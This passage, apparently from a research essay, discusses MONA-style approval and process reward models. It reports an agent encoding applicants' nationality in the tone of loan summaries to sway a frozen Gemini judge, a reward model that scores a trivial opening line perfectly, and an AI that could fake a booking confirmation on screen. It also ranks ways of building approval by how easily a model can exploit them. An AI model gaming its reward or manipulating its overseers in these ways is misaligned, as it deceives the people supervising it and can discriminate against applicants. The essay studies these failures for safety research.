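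Zhang and colleagues also found a shift toward outcomes in PRMs that other groups had released. In four of them, the final step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The team attributes this to the practice of developing PRMs to pick solutions with correct answers.

Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the labels from the completions and the judge model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM they released was trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, and it reached an F1 of 73.5. Better labels had made it much better at finding errors, but it still wasn't safe to train against, because it later gave a perfect score to "Alright, let's solve this problem step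 by step."

### Letting a frozen model finish the task

In mathematics, a right answer is usually what the developers want, so labels based on results do limited harm. The danger is greater when a model can get a good measured result by bad means. Farquhar and colleagues count Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA rules out, and they tested what happens when developers use such methods anyway.

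The new test reused the loan task, where one-step training had kept nationality out of the decisions when a monitor scored the summaries. This time, a frozen copy of Gemini that had never trained on the task read the summary and made a decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still used a one-step horizon.

The multi-step hack returned. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions varied with that tone. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the loan decisions changed.

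Two summaries from an agent with ordinary training show how subtle this can be. The applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it described her as English, the agent gave the same figures but warned that she had very little disposable income.

One-step training gave no protection because the first step's score already included the reward from the second step. Suppose the frozen model accepts 80% of applicants with a warm summary and 20% of those with a cool one. An agent that writes warmly about Welsh applicants and coolly about English ones will get a matching decision 80% of the time, for an average approval of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An honest summary of the finances can get at most 0.4. The agent gets the 0.6 immediately, so it doesn't need to optimize for its own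 later decision.

This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, which doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate approval. The agent had an incentive to influence only the simulated decision that determined its approval, not the real one. But a summary that influences a frozen copy of Gemini will probably influence other readers with similar habits, so the practical result is much the same.

The test also shows that freezing the second model isn't a sufficient safeguard. Freezing prevents the agent from developing a code with its future self, but the frozen model still reacts predictably, and training can find those reactions. In the comments on a post by Farquhar and colleagues, a contributor to the project described his earlier idea of rewarding a strong model for how well a weaker one finishes the strong model's work. He acknowledged that there, too, the strong model might manipulate the weak one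 into a multi-step hack.

### Six ways to build approval

The frozen model is one point on a range. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action if it would help them do so. A model can still persuade the overseer that a useless action would help. But it gains nothing by preparing a trick that the overseer would never carry out. This is one of the safest options and also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.
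2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the model carries on, without seeing what the model does next. The overseer now only has to recognize a good plan. A model can exploit plans that promise a good result for reasons the overseer misunderstands, as with the propaganda in Ngo's novel. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models.
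3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a hired research team. A model can exploit a predictor that cares only about being right. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high reward and never mention why.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the reward they earn becomes the approval. A model can nudge the overseer into completing a hack without realizing it. The frozen-model test demonstrated this, with Gemini in the overseer's place.
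5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, every multi-step hack pays as well as it does under ordinary training. A realistic simulator leaves some things out, so hacks that depend on those things lose their reward.
6. The overseer plays out the whole episode in the real environment and does the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning. Every hack that ordinary training rewards is available again, and MONA adds nothing.

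Math-Shepherd's labels are close to the fourth and fifth options, since a model finishes the work and the label depends on the result. The objection that approval is a faster outcome is true of the last three options and partly true of the third, because a market that predicted rewards perfectly would give the same scores as a perfect simulation. In the first two, approval depends on an overseer seeing why an action helps, which the critics' description leaves out.

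The order comes from reasoning about incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues leave it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting. Showing results to overseers can also help. To reduce sycophancy, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that overseers see the simulated consequences of an AI's advice before rating it. Advice that flatters the user may look worse once the overseer sees what it leads to. Hindsight can therefore weaken a single-step hack while rewarding multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to withhold the results and address single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. That is reasonable if multi-step hacks are the greater danger, but it depends on those tools working.

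### Approval that contains mistakes

Even an overseer who never looks at results will misjudge some steps. Farquhar and colleagues studied this in the Camera Dropbox gridworld. They computed approval from the best policy for the reward they wanted, then added random noise. That reward gave 1 point for the first box and took away 1 point for each further box.

In one setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as much as the reward for a box. A wasted move usually loses only 0.01 or 0.02 points, so even much less noise can hide the difference between a useful move and a wasted one. This helps explain why one-step agents with noisy approval often failed at the task and why a longer horizon helped. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

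The exact approval in this experiment is also unrealistically good. The researchers needed a reward function that already penalized the second box to compute it. Developers with such a function could train on it directly and wouldn't need MONA. A practical system would have to learn approval from examples, which Heath tried in March 2026.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on moves sampled from gridworld episodes. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other the probability that it was hacking. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in DeepMind's runs with exact approval.

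These figures don't measure how much learned approval reduces performance, because this single-author pilot used far shorter runs than DeepMind's. The best run had 1,536 training steps. If a training step is one move, as is usual in the software Heath used, that is about 30 episodes of 50 moves, probably too few for the agent to learn either the task or the hack. Heath adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior.

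His design also avoids the hardest part of the problem. MONA is mainly meant to protect against hacks that nobody has recognized, but the second classifier needs examples of hacking, so somebody must already be able to recognize the hack. A stronger test would be to train the approval model without any examples of the hack, and then train the agent long enough for it to master the task.

### Letting the overseer see the immediate result

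Shah proposes an exception in which the overseer of an AI using a computer sees the screen right after each action. This exception is harder to classify than any of the six options. Approval that depends on what a click produced can plainly be described as outcome supervision over one step.

MONA's own experiments already included some of this. In both language tasks, the reward for the last step depended on an immediate result, which software checked by running the program against the tests or comparing the loan decision with the label. When a reader asked whether the overseer model could choose the actions itself, the researchers replied that the agents had improved beyond their starting point, partly because of feedback that didn't come from an AI, such as whether the code passed its tests. An agent can therefore learn things from immediate results that it can't learn from its overseer's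 opinion.

The boundary between approval and outcome supervision is thus a matter of degree, and "immediate" needs a stricter meaning than "soon". The frozen-model test suggests that the overseer should score an action before any other decision-maker the agent can influence responds to it. Approval went wrong in that test because another decision-maker acted between the summary and the score, and the agent could influence that decision. When an AI clicks a link, ordinary software loads the page, so the AI hasn't persuaded anyone. In a conversation, however, the next thing the overseer sees is the user's reply. Approval based on that reply would reward the AI for flattering or manipulating the user, even within one step. The same problem arises if the action starts another AI agent and the overseer waits for its report.

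The overseer also needs evidence they can trust. An AI that can write to the screen could display "Booking confirmed" without booking anything, so the evidence should come from a source that the action can't alter, such as the restaurant's records. The overseer should still be free to reject a good result if they don't understand how it came about. Otherwise the result replaces their judgment, and the AI has a reason to look for any action that produces the right screen.

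Waiting for the result has another drawback, because somebody has to carry out the action first. In Karnofsky's scheme, an auditor judges a risky proposal before anything happens. That protection disappears if the overseer waits to see what an email or a payment does. One commenter suggested letting the overseer undo an action that turns out badly. This would work for a mistaken click or a file edit, and developers could run other actions in a sealed copy of the system. If an action can't be undone or contained, the overseer would have to decide whether to approve it without seeing the result.
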